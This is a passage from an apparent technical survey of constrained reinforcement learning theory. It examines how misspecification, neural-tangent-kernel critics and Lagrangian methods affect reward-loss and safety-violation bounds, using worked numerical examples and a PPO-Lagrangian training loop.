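Lu and colleagues extend the $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ rate to log-linear policies (softmax over a linear score). The extension requires a misspecification error $\omega$ of at most order $\varepsilon^4$, which is $10^{-4}$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants. It also fits the action values at a fixed set of up to $d(d+1)/2$ state-action pairs, or 2,080 for $d=64$ features. Measuring the values at these pairs directly would require a simulator that can start from any of them.

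Mondal and Aggarwal (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, come closer to neural policies. Their result requires order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples when the policy class is complete, meaning that it has no approximation error (this is unrelated to Bellman completeness). For incomplete classes the rate improves to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, but only when $\varepsilon$ is below the sixth root of the approximation error. According to Lu and colleagues, guaranteeing accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires an approximation error of at most order $\varepsilon^6$. The faster rate applies only when the error is larger than $\varepsilon^6$, so it is not a reason to use a less expressive network.

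Lu and colleagues also assume a single constraint and Fisher non-degeneracy for this result. Fisher non-degeneracy means that every small change in the weights changes the policy at a rate bounded away from zero. A ReLU network violates it, because doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged.

Deep safe RL normally deploys the last network, as Lu and colleagues point out, and the standard Lagrangian loop has neither the penalty on $\lambda$ nor the recovery run. The alternating robot's safety would then depend on whether training stopped after an even or odd number of episodes. If every network were saved and one that meets the budget were deployed, the robot would be safe but would earn 10 instead of the optimal 15, because none of the saved policies mixes the two routes.

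## How violation bounds degrade when the function class is wrong

Most of the theorems so far assume that the function class contains the right functions exactly. Any features a designer could write down for a robot will miss them by some amount, so it matters how quickly the guarantees weaken as the misspecification error $\omega$ grows from zero. Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs*, work this out with explicit constants. They assume that every policy $\pi$ has a weight vector $w_\pi$ with

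$$\big|Q^\pi(s,a)-\langle\phi(s,a),w_\pi\rangle\big|\le\omega\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$

for reward values and cost values alike. Since $\omega$ covers every state, action and policy, one badly described corner of the room sets it for the whole problem.

The worked example for this section has $d=100$ features, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\omega=0.001$. With this $\gamma$, values lie between 0 and 10, so $\omega$ is 1/10,000 of the range. For comparison, the on-policy Humanoid critics of Fujimoto and colleagues had an average error of 2% of the true value, although that figure also includes errors from training.

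### From ω to the critic

Tian and colleagues' algorithm plans in a simulator that can restart from any state it has already visited. The algorithm keeps a *core set* of state-action pairs whose features cover those of every state visited so far. From each pair it simulates many trajectories, averages the discounted reward and cost, and fits the two critics to these averages by ridge regression. If a trajectory reaches a state that the core set doesn't cover, the algorithm adds a new pair and collects data for it. It then updates the policy with a softmax step and updates $\lambda$. To save queries, it reuses each batch of trajectories for several updates, reweighting them by how likely the current policy is to produce them. It outputs the mixture of all the policies.

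Because the regression targets are measured returns and not backups of the critic itself, the method does not need Bellman completeness, and errors do not compound from round to round as they did in the two-state example. The error grows only once, in the regression. With $N$ pairs in the core set, and ignoring sampling noise and the ridge penalty, the critic is wrong by at most

$$\omega+\omega\sqrt N.$$

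The first $\omega$ is the part of the true values that the features cannot represent. The second term appears because each measured return may differ from the best linear fit by $\omega$, and the regression spreads these deviations to pairs it has not measured. Since $N$ is of order $d$ up to a logarithm, the critic error is of order $\omega\sqrt d$. In the example, it is 0.011 when $N=d$.

### Where the √d comes from

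Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, isolated this factor in a one-step problem. A learner chooses among $k$ actions whose rewards lie within $\omega$ of a linear function of $d$ features. It measures a few actions, fits a linear function and predicts the rest. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the measured rewards. A 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the learner can choose which actions to measure so that the absolute values of the weights never sum to more than $\sqrt d$. If every measurement is off by $\omega$ and each error has the same sign as its weight, the errors shift the prediction by up to $\omega\sqrt d$.

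A slightly cruder choice needs only about $4d\log\log d+16$ measurements, regardless of the number of actions, and the learner's action is then within $2\omega(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best one. With 100 features, that is about 630 measurements and a loss of at most 0.03 in the example.

Getting much closer to $\omega$ can be very expensive, because nearly orthogonal feature vectors can hide one secret action among many, as in the exponential lower bound for linear optimal values. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some feature maps, accuracy $\delta>\omega$ takes at least

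$$\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{d-1}{8}\big(\tfrac{\omega}{\delta}\big)^2\Big)$$

measurements. With 100 features, that is about 118,000 for $\delta$ just above $\omega$, but only 11 for $\delta=2\omega$. With 10,000 features, even $\delta=10\omega$ takes about 134,000. The $\sqrt d$ is therefore unavoidable in general, though the lower bound has little force in small dimensions.

Ordinary regression does not have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues point out that its average squared error after $n$ samples is of order $d/n+\omega^2$, with no $d$ multiplying $\omega$, because the test cases come from the same distribution as the data. An agent chooses its own test cases, so a small average error on the data does not guarantee a small error on the cases it chooses.

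Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (*Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, 2022) and Lu and colleagues use the same argument to bound critic error.

### From the critic to the policy and the price

The policy update uses the combined score $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$. Since $\lambda$ can be as large as its cap $U$, the score can be wrong by $1+U$ times the critic error. Tian and colleagues set $U=2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, which is 20 for a margin of 1 and 200 for a margin of 0.1. An error in the score can affect the choice of action at every step, which multiplies it by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 here. In their proof, the comparison with the best safe policy contributes four times the score error at this rate, and the multiplier update, which relies on the estimated cost at the starting state, contributes at most one more. Altogether,

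$$\text{reward loss}\;\le\;\frac{5(1+U)(1+\sqrt N)}{1-\gamma}\,\omega+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects the errors that more queries and more updates remove. Up to constants and logarithms, this is $\sqrt d\,\omega/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta)+\varepsilon$, and their theorem gives the same bound for the violation. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the example gives 1 for a margin of 1, and 10 for a margin of 0.1. Since no value exceeds 10, features accurate to one part in 10,000 guarantee nothing when the margin is 1% of the range.

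### Violation does not need the 1/ζ

This theorem's violation bound is looser than it has to be. The lemma behind it bounds the violation by the same expression divided by $U-\lambda^*$, which is the usual way to turn a Lagrangian gap into a violation bound. Tian and colleagues observe that $1/(U-\lambda^*)\le\zeta(1-\gamma)\le1$ and replace the factor by 1, so that one expression covers both quantities. Liu, Yang and Vaswani also replace it by 1 in their analysis of linear CMDPs.

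The following calculation is not in Tian and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their lemma. Because $U$ is twice the bound on $\lambda^*$, the difference $U-\lambda^*$ is at least $U/2$, so

$$\frac{1+U}{U-\lambda^*}\;\le\;2+\frac2U\;=\;2+\zeta(1-\gamma)\;\le\;3.$$

The part of the violation that comes from $\omega$ is therefore at most $15(1+\sqrt N)\,\omega/(1-\gamma)$. This bound has one fewer factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ than the stated bound and no factor of $1/\zeta$, which appears only in the reward loss.

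The published bounds of Jain and colleagues have the same form. If $\zeta$ is treated as a constant, the reward loss is of order $\sqrt d\,\omega/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the violation is of order $\sqrt d\,\omega/(1-\gamma)$. In their detailed bound, the critic error enters the violation with a factor of $\zeta(1+2U)=\zeta+4/(1-\gamma)$, so a small margin $\zeta$ does not increase this factor.

If the cost critic is 0.1 too low, the policy can exceed the cost limit by about 0.1, regardless of the optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$. If the critic is 0.1 too high, the policy gives up reward to reduce cost more than it needs to. This can lose about $0.1\lambda^*$ in reward, and $\lambda^*$ may be as large as $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$.

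The table follows the error through the proof for the example, with the constants included and $N=d$.

| | Margin 1 | Margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap $U$ | 20 | 200 |
| Error of each critic | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Error of the combined score | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Bound on reward loss | 11.6 | 111 |
| Bound on violation, as stated | 11.6 | 111 |
| Bound on violation, keeping $U-\lambda^*$ | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The reward bounds exceed 10 and are vacuous in both columns, while the violation bound in the last row still rules out most of the possible violations. That bound depends on taking $N=d$. The algorithm builds its core set as it runs, and the proof only limits the set to $4d\ln(1+4/\alpha)$ pairs, where $\alpha$ is the ridge penalty. With $\varepsilon=1$, a margin of 1 and weights of norm at most 10, that is about 9,400 pairs, so $\sqrt N$ is about 97 instead of 10. The last violation bound then rises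 to just over 10 and is vacuous too. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how close real problems come to these bounds.

In the same inequality, the ratio $(1+U)/(U-\lambda^*)$ falls towards 1 as the cap $U$ grows, so a cap that is too large loosens the reward bound but not the violation bound. A cap below $\lambda^*$ gives no violation bound. A designer who is unsure of the margin should therefore underestimate it, which makes the cap larger.

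Other primal-dual methods degrade faster. According to Jain and colleagues, the violation bound for an earlier natural policy gradient method by Ding and others has a term proportional to the fourth root of $\omega$, so halving that term requires features 16 times as accurate. The term also grows with the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often episodes start there. This ratio can be infinite, for instance if a robot always starts at the same spot. Fitting the critic on a well-chosen core set removes the ratio from the bound.

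### Tightening the budget

Under relaxed feasibility, Tian and colleagues need no condition on $\omega$, because their result includes the extra error. For strict feasibility, they tighten the budget by $\Delta$, as Vaswani and colleagues do, and choose $\Delta=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta/8$ to keep the total reward loss below $\varepsilon$.

Sampling error can be made small enough to fit inside $\Delta$ by running more simulations, but the error from $\omega$ cannot. Their theorem therefore assumes, up to constants and logarithms, that

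$$\omega\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^3}{1+\sqrt d}.$$

For $\varepsilon=1$, a tenth of the range, the threshold is $9.1\times10^{-5}$ with a margin of 1 and $9.1\times10^{-7}$ with a margin of 0.1. The example's $\omega$ of 0.001 is 11 times too large in the first case and 1,100 times too large in the second. Accepting a larger reward loss doesn't help, because even with a margin of 1, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 11, more than the largest possible value. The constants in the appendix lower the threshold for a margin of 1 to about $4\times10^{-8}$.

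The number of simulator queries is of order $d^2/(\varepsilon^3\zeta^6(1-\gamma)^{14})$, or $10^{18}$ for a margin of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. More queries would not relax the condition on $\omega$. The algorithm also does not measure $\omega$, so a designer whose features fail the condition would still get a policy, with no sign that the guarantee does not apply.

Part of this severity comes from the rounding described above. If the violation from $\omega$ is only of order $\sqrt d\,\omega/(1-\gamma)$, then a $\Delta$ of that order is enough. It lowers the reward by order $\sqrt d\,\omega/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta)$, which is no worse than the loss the algorithm already incurs. The condition then becomes $\omega\lesssim\varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)^2/\sqrt d$, though this calculation again goes beyond the paper. This condition is weaker than the published one by a factor of 10 for a margin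 of 1 and 100 for a margin of 0.1.

The constants still rule out the example, because with a margin of 1, the violation from $\omega$ can be about 1.1. The designer would have to tighten the budget by more than the margin, and no policy could meet the tightened budget.

### The same error in every episode

The bounds of Tian and colleagues apply to a single returned policy. During online learning, a constant error in each episode adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bound on net violation over $K$ episodes is a statistical term of $10\sqrt K$ plus a fixed excess of 0.1 per episode. After 10,000 episodes, each part contributes 1,000. After a million episodes, the statistical part contributes 10,000 and the fixed part 100,000. The bound on average violation per episode never falls below 0.1.

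*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) has a bound of this form, even though its algorithm is tabular and has no function class to misspecify. In each episode, the algorithm runs a primal-dual loop on its estimated model with a budget loosened by $\tau$. The bound on net violation is the sum of a learning term of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, $K$ times the inner loop's remaining optimization error, and $\tau K$. For a given $K$, the designer can make the last two terms small by running the loop more accurately and loosening the budget less. A misspecification error would also be multiplied by $K$, but no setting of the algorithm would reduce it.

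The violation itself can grow linearly, not only the bound on it. The earlier robot whose two routes had identical features took each route half the time, whatever the multiplier. If those routes cost 25.2 and 24.9 hazard steps and the budget is 25, $\omega$ is only 0.15, but the robot's expected cost is 25.05 per episode. It therefore exceeds its budget by an expected 500 hazard steps over 10,000 episodes.

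Lattimore and colleagues prove a similar result for reward in bandits. Over $n$ rounds, their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{dn}+\omega n\sqrt d$, up to logarithms, and they show that this is the best possible when the number of actions is comparable to $n$. The two terms are equal at $n=1/\omega^2$, whatever the number of features. With $\omega=0.001$ and rewards that differ by at most 1, the term from the fixed error is the larger one after about a million rounds.

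### Large errors that do less harm

Because $\omega$ is a maximum over all states and actions, a large error in a rarely visited state can determine its value. If a critic is wrong by 1 in a corner that the robot visits once in 1,000 steps, and exact elsewhere, then $\omega$ is 1 but the average error is 0.001. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) only requires the error to be small on average over the states and actions that a policy visits. Methods that evaluate policies from measured returns already had this kind of robustness, but the best of them needed order $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples. Li and Yang achieve it for value-based and model-based methods with order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

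Their algorithm keeps every function close enough to the best fit, allowing for both noise and misspecification, and follows the most optimistic one. The true function may be outside the class, so the estimates may not be optimistic in every state, but the proof shows that they are nearly optimistic on average over the states the optimal policy visits. Regret is of order $(\sqrt K+\omega K)$ times a polynomial in $H$ and the complexity of the class, where $\omega$ is now the average error. A second version achieves the same order without needing $\omega$ as an input.

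Average error suits a budget on expected cost, so a constrained version of this result would be valuable, but Li and Yang consider only reward. The average error must also be small for each policy the algorithm might try. A constrained agent that seeks low estimated costs may start to visit the badly described corner much more often than once in 1,000 steps.

*Robust Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) allows for errors in the transition model. Its algorithm, CROP-VI, plans against the worst transition probabilities within a set distance of the estimated ones. If that distance is 0.01, for example, the policy must meet its budget even when 1% of the probability moves from safe next states to hazardous ones. For linear models, the paper proves that the learned policy is feasible in this worst case. It also shows that performance degrades gracefully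 when the model is only approximately linear. This is milder than the threshold of Tian and colleagues, but it does not by itself keep the cost within the budget.

The most optimistic result is for bandits without a constraint. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026) identifies conditions, which depend jointly on the problem and the function class, under which $\epsilon$-greedy and LinUCB achieve sublinear regret however large the misspecification. This is plausible because a learner that only has to find the best action can tolerate very wrong estimates as long as the best action still ranks first. If two actions have true values of 10 and 1, estimates of 4 and 3 lead to the right choice. A correct ranking is not enough for a cost critic, because its estimates have to be compared with a fixed budget.

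## Guarantees proved for neural critics

The regression proofs so far rely on a critic that is linear in its weights, which a neural network is not. Theorists have still proved regret and violation bounds for neural critics in constrained problems by treating a very wide network as a linear model. They add error terms for the critic and the policy to cover what this approximation leaves out.

### The NTK regime

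Write $Q(s,a;w)$ for a critic with weights $w$, and $w_0$ for its random initial weights. Its first-order expansion around $w_0$ is

$$Q_{\text{lin}}(s,a;w)=Q(s,a;w_0)+\big\langle\nabla_wQ(s,a;w_0),\,w-w_0\big\rangle.$$

This function is linear in $w$. Its features are the partial derivatives at the initial weights, one per weight, and training never changes them. The expansion is accurate only near $w_0$, so the algorithm keeps the weights in a ball $\|w-w_0\|\le R$ and projects them back whenever an update moves them outside it. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime.

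In a wide network, many weights contribute to the output, so each has to change only a little. For a fixed $R$ and a network of width $m$, the gap between $Q$ and $Q_{\text{lin}}$ inside the ball is of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. A critic in this regime can't learn a new feature that detects a hazard, so it has to build its cost estimate from the random features it started with.

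### The error of the policy class

NPG-PD, the natural policy gradient primal-dual method that Ding, Zhang, Başar and Jovanović published in 2020, handles policies with fewer weights than there are state-action pairs. The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. For policy weights $\theta$, the natural gradient is the direction $g$ that minimizes

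$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\langle g,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rangle-A_r(s,a)+\lambda A_c(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

over the states and actions that the current policy visits. For a softmax policy with one weight per state-action pair, the fit is exact. For a smaller class it leaves an error, and the proof needs that error on the visits of the optimal policy. The *transferred compatibility error* $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is an upper bound on it for all policies in the class and all allowed multipliers.

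Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and a single policy weight sets its probability of driving fast at both. At junction A, driving fast has an advantage of 1 and driving slowly has an advantage of $-1$. At junction B, these values are reversed. The current policy picks each speed half the time and spends 90% of its time at A. The best fit to the advantages then has a mean squared error of 0.36, averaged over the current policy's visits. If the optimal policy spends 90% of its time at B, the same fit has an error of 2.9 averaged over that policy's visits. The bound on average reward loss contains $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$, which is at least 1.7 here, although the reward per step is at most 1. More data would not reduce this error, but a separate weight for each junction would.

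### CRPO: no multiplier

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) uses no Lagrange multiplier. Each iteration fits a reward critic and a cost critic, then compares the estimated cost with the budget plus a small tolerance. If the cost is too high, the algorithm takes one natural gradient step to lower it. Otherwise, it adds the current policy to a list and takes one step to raise reward. It returns a policy drawn at random from the list.

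This avoids one weakness of the mixture policy in primal-dual methods, which can average 25 hazard steps by alternating between policies with 0 and 50. Here, every policy on the list had an estimated cost within the tolerance. The algorithm also doesn't need a Slater margin.

Their second theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of width $m$ for both policy and critics, with projection to a ball. After $T$ iterations, the reward loss and the violation are both of order

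$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\,m^{1/8}},$$

up to logarithms. For comparison, they give the violation rate of NPG-PD with function approximation as $T^{-1/4}$. The error term vanishes with width because the theorem assumes that every policy's values belong to a class of infinitely wide networks. It vanishes slowly, however, since halving it takes 256 times the width. At $\gamma=0.99$ it falls below the largest possible value of 100 only when $m$ exceeds $10^{24}$, ignoring constants.

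The dependence on $T$ may also be worse than stated. The theorem sets the tolerance to order $m/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$ plus the width term, but the violation bound lacks the factor $m$. A listed policy can exceed the budget by the whole tolerance, so the bound with $m$ is safer to rely on. At a width of 512, making the $T$ term equally small takes about 262,000 times as many iterations with the factor $m$ as without it.

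### Linear critics in the average-reward setting

*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies long-run average reward and cost, so the robot's budget of 25 hazard steps per 1,000 becomes a rate of 0.025 per step. The critics are linear in given features, and the policy can come from any parameterized class that satisfies some regularity conditions.

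Consecutive steps of a robot are correlated, so a short stretch of driving gives a biased picture of its long-run behaviour. The bias fades over the *mixing time* $\tau$, the number of steps after which the robot's state hardly depends on where it started. To reduce the bias without long stretches, the algorithm uses *multilevel Monte Carlo*. It draws a number $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$, collects $2^j$ steps, and computes

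$$g_1+2^j\,\big(g_{2^j}-g_{2^{j-1}}\big),$$

where $g_n$ is the average update direction over the first $n$ steps. The factor $2^j$ cancels the probability $2^{-j}$, so in expectation the differences telescope and only the longest average remains. With a maximum length of 1,024, the estimate has the bias of a 1,024-step average but uses about 10 steps on average.

With $T$ steps and a known mixing time $\tau$, reward loss and violation are both of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}+T^{-1/2}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the mean squared error of the linear critic for the policy it fits worst. If the mixing time is unknown, the rate is $T^{-1/2+\epsilon}$, provided $T$ is at least of order $\tau^{2/\epsilon}$. For $\tau=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this requires on the order of $10^{40}$ steps. Xu and colleagues state that the error terms prevent a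 guarantee of zero violation, however long the run.

### Multi-layer critics at the rate T^(-1/4)

Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, replaced the linear critics with multi-layer networks in the NTK regime. Their algorithm runs about $\sqrt T$ rounds, each with four steps:

1. It resets both critics to their initial weights and sets the running averages of reward and cost to zero.
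2. For about $\sqrt T$ updates, it collects driving data of random length, updates the running averages, and moves the critics' weights along the multilevel estimate of the temporal-difference update. It uses the gradients at the initial weights and projects back into the ball each time.
3. For another $\sqrt T$ updates, it fits the natural gradients $g_r$ and $g_c$ to the critics' temporal-difference errors.
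4. It moves the policy weights by $\alpha(g_r-\lambda g_c)$ and updates $\lambda$ by the usual rule, with step size $\beta$ and a cap of $2/\zeta$, comparing the running average of observed costs per step with the budget. Both step sizes are $T^{-1/4}$.

The multiplier update therefore doesn't use the neural cost critic directly. An error in the critic affects safety by changing the policy update, and so the costs the robot later incurs.

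Reward loss and violation are both of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}+T^{-1/4}+m^{-1/4}$. The rate in $T$ is slower because of the projection. A critic's random errors largely average out over the rounds, but its bias does not. For a linear critic, Xu and colleagues could make the bias small even with few updates per round. With projection, Satheesh and colleagues can bound the squared bias only by the full mean squared error, which falls like $1/n$ after $n$ updates. With $\sqrt T$ updates per round, this gives a bound on the bias of order $T^{-1/4}$.

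### Training for a random length

Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, recover $T^{-1/2}$ by also randomizing how long the critic trains. They run about $T$ rounds. Take $T=10^6$, and set the constants that the theorem leaves open to 1. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$.
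2. Starting from the same initial weights every time, it trains a copy of each critic for 56 projected updates. If $56\cdot2^j$ is at most $10^6$, it also trains one copy for $56\cdot2^j$ updates and one for half as many, on shared data.
3. It combines the copies into $Q_{56}+2^j(Q_{56\cdot2^j}-Q_{28\cdot2^j})$, where the subscript is the number of updates. The running averages of reward and cost get the same treatment.
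4. It estimates the natural gradient with about $\ln^2T$ updates, then moves the policy and $\lambda$ as before, with step sizes of $T^{-1/2}$.

In expectation, the combined critic equals one trained for 917,504 updates, but the average round takes only 784 updates. The individual estimates are noisy because, about once in 16,000 rounds, the algorithm multiplies the difference between two critics by 16,384. The critic's mean squared error stays of constant order however large $T$ is, and the small policy steps average out the errors across rounds. The theorem therefore allows the cost critic to be badly wrong in any particular round, and a designer who inspected the critic from a single round would learn little about the current policy's safety.

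The better rate matters a lot when the budget is small. The violation bound of Satheesh and colleagues includes the term $1/(\zeta\beta K)$ for $K$ rounds, which arises because the multiplier starts at zero. If the robot's safest policy has 5 hazard steps per 1,000, its margin $\zeta$ under the budget of 0.025 is 0.02 per step. This term alone then exceeds the whole budget unless $\beta K$ is above 2,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that requires $T=1.6\times10^{13}$ at their settings and about $4\times10^6$ at those of Naskar and Aggarwal.

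Both theorems bound the expected cost averaged over all rounds, so a safe policy in one round can offset an unsafe one in another. Naskar and Aggarwal's bound also holds only with high probability over the critics' random initial weights.

### What the two theorems assume

- **Ergodicity.** Under every policy, the robot can reach every state from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. A robot that can park breaks this assumption, because under the policy "always park" it never leaves its spot. Satheesh and colleagues acknowledge that policies in driving and robotics may lead to states with no exit, such as a system failure.
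- **Finite spaces.** Naskar and Aggarwal assume finitely many states and actions. Satheesh and colleagues list their result as valid for infinite state and action spaces, although their setup gives the action space a size $A$.
- **Smooth activations.** The activation function and its slope must not change abruptly. Sigmoid, ELU and GeLU qualify, and ReLU does not.
- **Projection.** The critic's weights stay in the ball around $w_0$, with $R$ of order $\ln T$.
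- **A known Slater margin.** The margin must exist within the parameterized policy class, and the algorithm needs to know it to set the cap on $\lambda$.
- **A well-behaved policy class.** The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ has norm at most $G$ and changes smoothly with $\theta$. The class also satisfies Fisher non-degeneracy, which means that the Fisher matrix, the average outer product of this gradient with itself, has no eigenvalue below some $\mu_F>0$.
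- **Bounded approximation errors.** Both $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ are finite.

The Fisher condition is hard to satisfy as a policy becomes nearly deterministic. With two actions and one weight, the Fisher matrix is the number $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first action, so it falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.001 at $p=0.999$.

Naskar and Aggarwal's proof uses two conditions that are not in their numbered list. The ball must contain the weights the critic is converging to, and the matrix that drives the linearized critic must have a trivial kernel, so that every change of weights affects the update. If there are finitely many state-action pairs, a wide enough network violates the second condition, because it has more weights than pairs and some change of weights therefore leaves every linearized output the same. The gap may be repairable,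 because such changes do not affect the critic's estimates. Satheesh and colleagues restrict their argument to directions outside the kernel.

### How the remaining errors scale

With $T$ and $m$ large, the bounds reduce to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}$ times factors that the order notation hides. The appendix of Satheesh and colleagues shows them for the critic's part:

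$$\text{reward: }\Big(1+\frac2\zeta\Big)\frac{G\tau}{\mu_F}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}},\qquad\text{violation: }\Big(1+\frac\zeta2\Big)\frac{G\tau}{\mu_F}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}.$$

As with linear features, a small margin increases the reward loss but hardly affects the violation. For the robot with $\zeta=0.02$, the first factor is 101 for reward and 1.01 for violation.

The factor $G/\mu_F$ is a bigger problem. The Fisher matrix has one eigenvalue per policy weight, and their sum is at most $G^2$. With $d$ weights, the smallest eigenvalue is at most $G^2/d$, so $G/\mu_F$ is at least $d/G$. For a policy network with 80,000 weights and $G=10$, that is at least 8,000. With a mixing time of 100 steps, the critic's root-mean-square error would have to be below about $3\times10^{-8}$ to keep this term under the budget of 0.025. This calculation is not in the papers, which treat $G$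 and $\mu_F$ as constants. The usual way to reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is to use a richer policy class, which can increase $G/\mu_F$ and so amplify the critic's error.

Neither theorem shows that $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ vanishes with width. A wider network makes the linear expansion more accurate, but $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ measures how far the true values lie from the linearized class inside the ball. If the gradient has norm at most 1, moving the weights by at most $R$ from $w_0$ changes the output by at most $R$, which is 13.8 for $R=\ln T$ and $T=10^6$. A robot about to spend 100 steps crossing a hazard has a relative cost of almost 100, which exceeds this bound at any width.

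The printed formulas are even more restrictive. Both 2026 papers multiply by $1/\sqrt m$ in every layer and again at the output, while the CRPO network does so only at the output. With one hidden layer, the extra factor limits the change in output to about $R/\sqrt m$, or 0.014 at a width of one million. The critic would be close to zero everywhere, and widening it would increase $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$. The extra factor is probably a notation error, but a critic implemented as printed could hardly learn.

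The policy's error $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ doesn't depend on the critic's width at all.

### Which of the five assumptions are gone

| Assumption | Satheesh and colleagues, Naskar and Aggarwal | CRPO with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Restated as $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ | Assumed for infinitely wide networks |
| Bellman completeness | Not needed | Not needed |
| Known cost features | Replaced by random features; the misfit goes into $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ | Replaced by random features |
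| Known Slater margin | Still needed | Not needed |
| Planning oracle | Replaced by a gradient step; the misfit goes into $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ | Replaced by a gradient step |

These methods don't need completeness because they collect fresh data from the current policy. The two-state critic diverged because its data did not match the policy. When the data match, the temporal-difference solution is stable, and in the average-reward analysis its error is at most of order $\tau\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}$. The algorithms therefore can't reuse old data as SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag do.

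The algorithms also have no exploration bonus. The two average-reward theorems instead rely on ergodicity, which means every policy eventually reaches every state. If some state takes a million steps to reach by chance, $\tau$ and the bounds are large.

### Distance from a practical critic

A practical cost critic might have 60 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 units, which gives about 293,000 weights. The usual optimizer is Adam, which scales each weight's step separately. Training does not project the weights, and each round starts from the previous round's weights instead of $w_0$.

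Naskar and Aggarwal's theorem sets the network width to order $T$. With $T=4\times10^6$ and a width of $T$, a single matrix between two hidden layers would have $1.6\times10^{13}$ weights and take up 64 terabytes. One term in Satheesh and colleagues' error bound for the critic grows like $\sqrt T/m$ at their settings, so training a network of the same width $m$ for longer makes the bound worse.

At a width of 512, the NTK ball is very small compared with how far Adam can move the weights. The second hidden layer has 262,144 weights, and within a ball of radius 13.8 they can change by only about 2.7% of their initial size on average. Their initial size is about 0.044 in the usual parameterization, so the average allowed change is about 0.0012. With a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam could move the weights that far in about four steps in the same direction.

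The loss of feature rank and plasticity in deep RL also suggests that practical critics leave the NTK regime, because a critic with fixed features would fit new targets as well late in training as at the start. Satheesh and colleagues call their reliance on the regime a limitation, since it restricts how well the network can learn features, and suggest mean-field theory as one way beyond it.

An engineer can test a particular critic by evaluating $Q_{\text{lin}}$ at the trained weights and comparing it with the network's output on held-out states. This requires one directional derivative per state, which takes little compute even for large networks. If the two differ by more than the margin that matters for the budget, the linear model behind these theorems doesn't describe that critic. If they agree, the linear approximation is sound, but $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ could still be large,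 because a critic can stay close to its expansion and still estimate the cost inaccurately.

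## How Lagrangian deep safe RL behaves in experiments

An engineer can find out what a trained policy costs by running it, with none of the five assumptions. The usual algorithm in such experiments is PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag), which Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium popularized, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study they revised and retitled in March 2026, ran it for 35 million steps at a time. That is 1,750 rounds of the following loop:

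1. The current policy runs for 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes, and the algorithm records the average cost per episode.
2. A reward critic and a cost critic, each a network with two layers of 512 units, learn to predict discounted future reward and cost. From their predictions and the observed data, the algorithm estimates the advantages $A_r$ and $A_c$ of each action taken.
3. The algorithm combines the two into $(A_r-\lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$. Without the division, a large $\lambda$ would produce very large policy steps.
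4. The policy network makes up to 20 passes over the data with PPO's clipped objective and stops early if the new policy has moved too far from the old one.
5. The multiplier becomes $\max\{\lambda+0.035\,(\text{average cost}-b),\,0\}$.

As in the algorithm of Satheesh and colleagues, the cost critic's errors affect $\lambda$ only through the policy. Step 2 further limits their effect, because the advantage estimates mainly use observed costs for about the next 17 steps and the critic after that.

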